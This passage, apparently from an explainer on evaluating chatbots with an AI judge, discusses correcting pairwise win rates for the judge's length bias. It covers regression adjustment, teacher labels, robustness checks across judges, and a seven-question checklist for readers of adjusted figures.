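The interval for the main result is entirely above 50%, which meets the company's rule for switching to A. Treating the measured length bias as exact would have made the interval slightly too narrow, at 53.4% to 59.1%. The regression coefficient of 0.90 is larger than the judge's bias of 0.50, probably because A's longer answers also tended to contain more useful content, but the two estimates are too imprecise for us to be sure of this.

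The evidence from teachers is weaker. The prediction-powered inference estimate, 55.5%, is close to the main result, but its interval includes 50%. The company can therefore say that this judge prefers the content of A's answers, but not yet that teachers do. Halving the width of that interval would take about 800 teacher verdicts instead of 200.

### Signs of trouble

A reader can use the length rows to check for lack of overlap. Here 133 pairs have similar lengths, and A's win rate on them is close to the 54.8% that the regression predicts for equal length. The raw win rate would be the only figure worth quoting if only three pairs had similar lengths, the coefficient's interval ran from −1 to 4, and full length control gave 47%, 53% or 55% depending on how the company measured length.

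Overadjustment shows up in the rows for the paired experiment and the teachers. Suppose the raw and length-controlled rates were still 58.0% and 54.8%, but the paired experiment had found a length bias of only 0.05, and teachers had favored A in 58% of 800 verdicts. Nearly all of the length coefficient would then reflect better content, and the length-controlled rate would understate A's advantage.

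The second table makes it easy to see when a result depends on one specification. If A had 54% with ties dropped but between 49% and 51% in every other row, a reader should treat the models as tied, even if the 54% was statistically significant. Readers should look most closely at the rows for other judges. Ayyagari listed 15 expected orderings of models, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held for every judge that evaluated them.

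### A checklist for readers

If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, readers should reject the adjusted figure. If the answer to one of the last three is no, the figure may still describe one judge's verdicts, but it is weak evidence about which model is better.

1. Has the evaluator said which preference the adjusted rate estimates, such as the preference at equal length or the preference without the judge's length bias?
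2. Does the raw win rate appear beside it, with an interval for each?
3. Did the evaluator resample whole prompts or voters, and refit every stage of the adjustment each time?
4. If the length coefficient comes from a regression, do at least 50 or so pairs have similar lengths?
5. Does a paired experiment, or a set of human labels from the same comparison, support the size of the adjustment?
6. Does the same model win with other measures of length, another rule for ties and a second judge?
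7. Did the evaluator fix the main analysis before seeing the results?
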